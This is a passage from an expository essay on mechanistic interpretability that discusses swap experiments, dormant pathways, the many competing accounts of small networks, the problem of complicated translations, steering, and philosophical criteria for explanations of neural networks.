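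Researchers can also use swaps to shape a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network until its internal values behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm. This method avoids guessing the algorithm afterwards, but it doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so researchers may swap a particular combination of values instead of all the values in a component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a swap can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use that combination.

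In an invented example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One of its components holds two numbers. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 for both, though setting it to a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". The model must therefore get these answers from another component.

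Now a researcher takes the sum of the two numbers from the Eiffel Tower sentence and inserts it into the Colosseum sentence, leaving the difference between them unchanged:

| | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum after the swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second number is now 1, so the model answers that the Colosseum is in Paris. The swap has turned a difference that the model ignores into a signal that it never normally receives. Makelov and colleagues call this signal's route to the output a dormant pathway. From the changed answer, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses this sum to tell the two landmarks apart. Here, the researcher could discover the mistake by swapping both numbers completely, because the component would then hold 2 and 0 and the model would still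 answer "Rome".

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". Their search of one layer found a combination of values that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier research had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Automatic searches are especially likely to produce such results, because they look for any combination that changes the output in the desired way.

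Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer might really carry the information, in two signals that normally cancel out but that the swap separates. But they expect to find such combinations in nearly every layer of this kind that lies between two parts of a network that pass the information on, and they think it unlikely that all those layers contain signals that cancel out.

Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should give up swaps. Elsewhere in the same model they found a combination that does carry the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model uses it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who use the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticise, have replied that its results are still useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a good reply if the aim is only to change the output, but it doesn't help somebody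 who wants to know what the model does when nobody is interfering with it.

### Many accounts that pass the same tests

Even if every swap works for the right reason, several accounts may do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output. It computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

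There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and answer 1 if the first check is true and the second is false. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right one is, and answer 1 if either check is true. Méloux and colleagues looked for such algorithms in the network using the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability.

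Some researchers start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest, and then try to interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average about 536 interpretations consistent with its internal values, for a total of over 45,000 accounts. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where swaps behave as it predicts. When Méloux and colleagues tried this with just two algorithms, both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

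Larger networks had even more competing accounts. When Méloux and colleagues increased each of the two layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of accounts, probably because the network had fewer spare units, but didn't reduce it to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

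Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. If either of two pipes can supply all the taps in a house, two people can each correctly say that a different pipe would be enough on its own. They disagree only if each also says that the water actually comes through the pipe they named. Similarly, 85 circuits can each be enough to compute XOR, but they can't each be the only part of the network that matters. Removing one unit at a time from the whole network would help show which units it depends on. More tests of this kind might eliminate many of the 45,000 accounts.

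Preferring the simplest account would also eliminate many of the competing accounts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it uses one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, in which an account must cover all of the network's internal states and researchers must justify leaving anything out. They also consider the view that we don't need a unique account if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. This seems right as long as the remaining accounts give the same predictions for every change we might want to make. If two accounts differ on whether removing a unit would have no effect or ruin the output, an engineer who plans to remove it needs to know which is true.

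### When the translation does the work

Researchers who think that a network spreads information over many units often translate a layer's values into new ones, swap some of those, and translate the result back. They usually train the translation to make as many swaps as possible turn out as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs that task.

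Suppose you want to know how well a stranger plays chess, but you don't share a language, so a grandmaster translates his moves for you. Good moves are evidence of the stranger's skill if she translates word for word, but may only be evidence of her own skill if she can translate however she likes.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues makes five assumptions:

1. the possible inputs form a list, which may be infinitely long, as pieces of text do;
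2. each layer's values are different for every input, so no information about the input gets lost;
3. for each layer and each possible output, some set of values in that layer would produce that output;
4. the network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order;
5. the network performs the task.

Under the second assumption, the translation can recover the input from the layer's values and then, in effect, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap. Under the third, it can always find values that make the rest of the network give this answer. The swaps succeed, but all the information about the algorithm is in the translation.

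To see whether this could happen in practice, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit an algorithm to the Pythia family of language models. The models had to complete sentences about two people, as in the example of Mary and John, and the algorithm first worked out which name came up again. With a complicated translation, the swaps were 100 per cent accurate even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The fit was also close in two small trained models that couldn't do the task. An engineer who looked only at the accuracy would think she had discovered how these models do a task they can't do.

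An obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers restrict themselves to linear ones, which form weighted sums of the original values. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations did badly at first, improved as the model learned the task and were nearly perfect only once training had finished. We would expect this if they were detecting something the model had learned.

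But a linear translation will miss any information that the network stores in a more complicated way, and there is good evidence that networks store some information like this. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear restriction in this case but admit that they can't justify it formally. They also point out that swaps with linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a simple translation may do some of the work. (The grandmaster might improve a move or two even if she has promised to translate literally.)

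Another remedy is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues learned a translation from sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. The translation had apparently captured facts about particular names rather than a general fact about the model. As with Ben and his list of pendulums, the new cases have to differ from the old ones in the right way. The 100 per cent figure for untrained models also came from sentences that weren't used to learn the translation, but those sentences could contain the same names.

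Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network and reporting the difference would also help. If the accuracy is 95 per cent for the trained network and 60 per cent for the untrained one, the account probably captures something the network has learned. Researchers can't tell whether it does if both figures are 100 per cent. Finally, they could count the translation as part of the account. Sutter and colleagues mention that people who work with probes faced the same problem, and that some responded by measuring a probe's description length. Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression is a reason to measure the translation's length too, because an account that needs an enormous translation isn't really short.

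### Steering

Instead of swapping in a value from another input, people can add something to a network's internal values to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. This is called steering. If h is a list of a layer's values, the steered values are

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. To make a language model more polite, for example, we could average its internal values over polite replies, subtract the average over rude ones and use the result as v.

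Steering can succeed without telling us much about how the network works. Suppose an engineer finds that adding a certain amount to a value in the loan program gets a loan for somebody who earns £55,000 and has missed a payment. She might have lowered the required income by £10,000 for everybody, or halved the extra £20,000 required after a missed payment. Either change would reduce this applicant's required income to £50,000, but only the first would also get a loan for somebody with a clean record who earns £35,000. Until she works out which change she made, she can get this applicant a loan but doesn't know why the change works.

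A swap tests a much more definite claim than steering does. If the account of the adding network is right, the output will be 12, whereas steering usually tests only whether the behaviour moves in the desired direction. Steering can also push a network into states that no input would produce, so it may change the behaviour through a dormant pathway.

Some evidence about how far to trust such control comes from a related technique, in which researchers edit a network's weights to change a fact it has learned. Makelov and colleagues cite research by Hase and others showing that these edits can work even in places where the network doesn't seem to store the fact. They argue that dormant pathways explain this, since such an edit has nearly the same effect as a swap along a single direction. They also cite findings that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. For instance,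 a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still recommend it to visitors to Paris. Successfully changing one fact is therefore poor evidence that the model will behave sensibly elsewhere.

Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers steering among many other methods, write that we still don't reliably control what networks do, and that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures. For now, it would be unwise to infer from a successful demonstration of steering that the people doing it understand the network or that the steering will work on new inputs.

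### What philosophers ask of these explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on its explanations. The explanations must be:

- model-level, so they are about the network itself;
- ontic, so they refer to things that are really there in the network;
- causal-mechanistic, so they give the steps by which the network gets from input to output;
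- falsifiable, so that tests could show them to be wrong.

A surrogate that imitates the bank's network fails the third condition, however accurate its scores are, because it doesn't describe the network's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. If the bank's program works out the required income first, an account with two separate checks is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

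This distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply without deciding how to match the values in an explanation with those in the network. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that a match means little if we can choose any translation between the two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour. A network does perform only one complete calculation on a given input, but people need a much simpler explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found many simpler ones that their tests couldn't tell apart.

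Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want explanations of how a whole system works. They criticise researchers who develop separate methods for separate purposes, such as counterfactual explanations for people who have been refused a loan. These methods may serve their purposes well, but Kästner and Crook argue that even a large collection of them won't let us predict how a system will behave in new situations, which we need to do if it is to be safe.

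CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, can classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this weakness. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers then found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain.

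The example shows that knowing about internal values can help people answer questions about inputs. It is weaker support for the claim that we need to understand the whole system, because the researchers explained the mistake after studying only a small part of CLIP. Somebody who had only seen the apple experiment could also have guessed that a label saying "piano" would work. The discovery about the units better explains why it would, and might suggest weaknesses that nobody has tried. A complete account of the system would presumably suggest more of them, but Kästner and Crook accept that looking for one may take much more time and labour.

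*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain life at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level. Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand.

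This removes some of the worry about having several accounts, since an engineer repairing the loan program and a researcher studying how such programs learn may reasonably divide it up differently. But it doesn't remove the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because they held the purpose and the kind of simplification constant. If two accounts with the same purpose imply different results from removing the same unit, at least one is wrong.

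Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. In CLIP, the vehicle might be a particular unit and the content might be phones. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse a vehicle's role in producing the output with what it represents. Swaps are good at showing the role but less good at showing exactly what the vehicle represents. If we only test a unit with ordinary phones, for example, we won't know whether it represents phones or small rectangular objects with screens.

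### Accounts that nobody can reason with

Somebody who knows how the adding network works can imagine the changes that the researchers make to it. If she imagines the first sum being 9 instead of 3, she can tell that the output would be 12. She therefore meets Wilkenfeld's definition, because she can slightly change her mental representation of the network and use it to draw correct conclusions. If we treat her account as a small theory, she also meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because she can tell without adding anything up that inserting a larger first sum will raise the output, and that the third number in the input that supplied that sum will make no difference.

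An account can pass every swap and still give nobody this ability. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and an engineer needs ten seconds for each. A single prediction will take her nearly three hours. She will probably let a computer work it out, but then she is no better off than somebody who changes the network itself and sees what happens. The account is accurate but opaque in the same way as the network, because it has too many steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about theories of how networks learn, saying that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use.

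Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that mechanistic interpretability depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies only to networks that have learned something general, since there may be nothing to understand in a network that has merely memorised its training data. They present the principle as a conjecture, and a few successful accounts of small networks are not enough to establish it.

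Researchers can sometimes make a large account usable by simplifying it further. If 200 of its 1,000 steps together work out the required income, the engineer can treat them as one step and examine them separately only when something goes wrong there. The shorter account is useful only if it still predicts the results of most swaps correctly. If a version with 20 steps is right about 90 per cent of them, the engineer might well use it to decide where to look for a fault, then go back to the longer one before she changes anything.

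This fits Wilkenfeld's later view that accuracy and ability are separate dimensions of understanding. Swaps measure how accurate an account is, but not how well anyone can use it. To test its use, researchers would have to give people the account, describe some swaps they haven't seen and ask them to predict the results. The experiment in which people used feature visualisations to predict a unit's response to a partly covered photograph came close, and the visualisations helped only a little. But it tested people on single units, whereas an engineer repairing a network would need to predict how changing one part would affect the final output.
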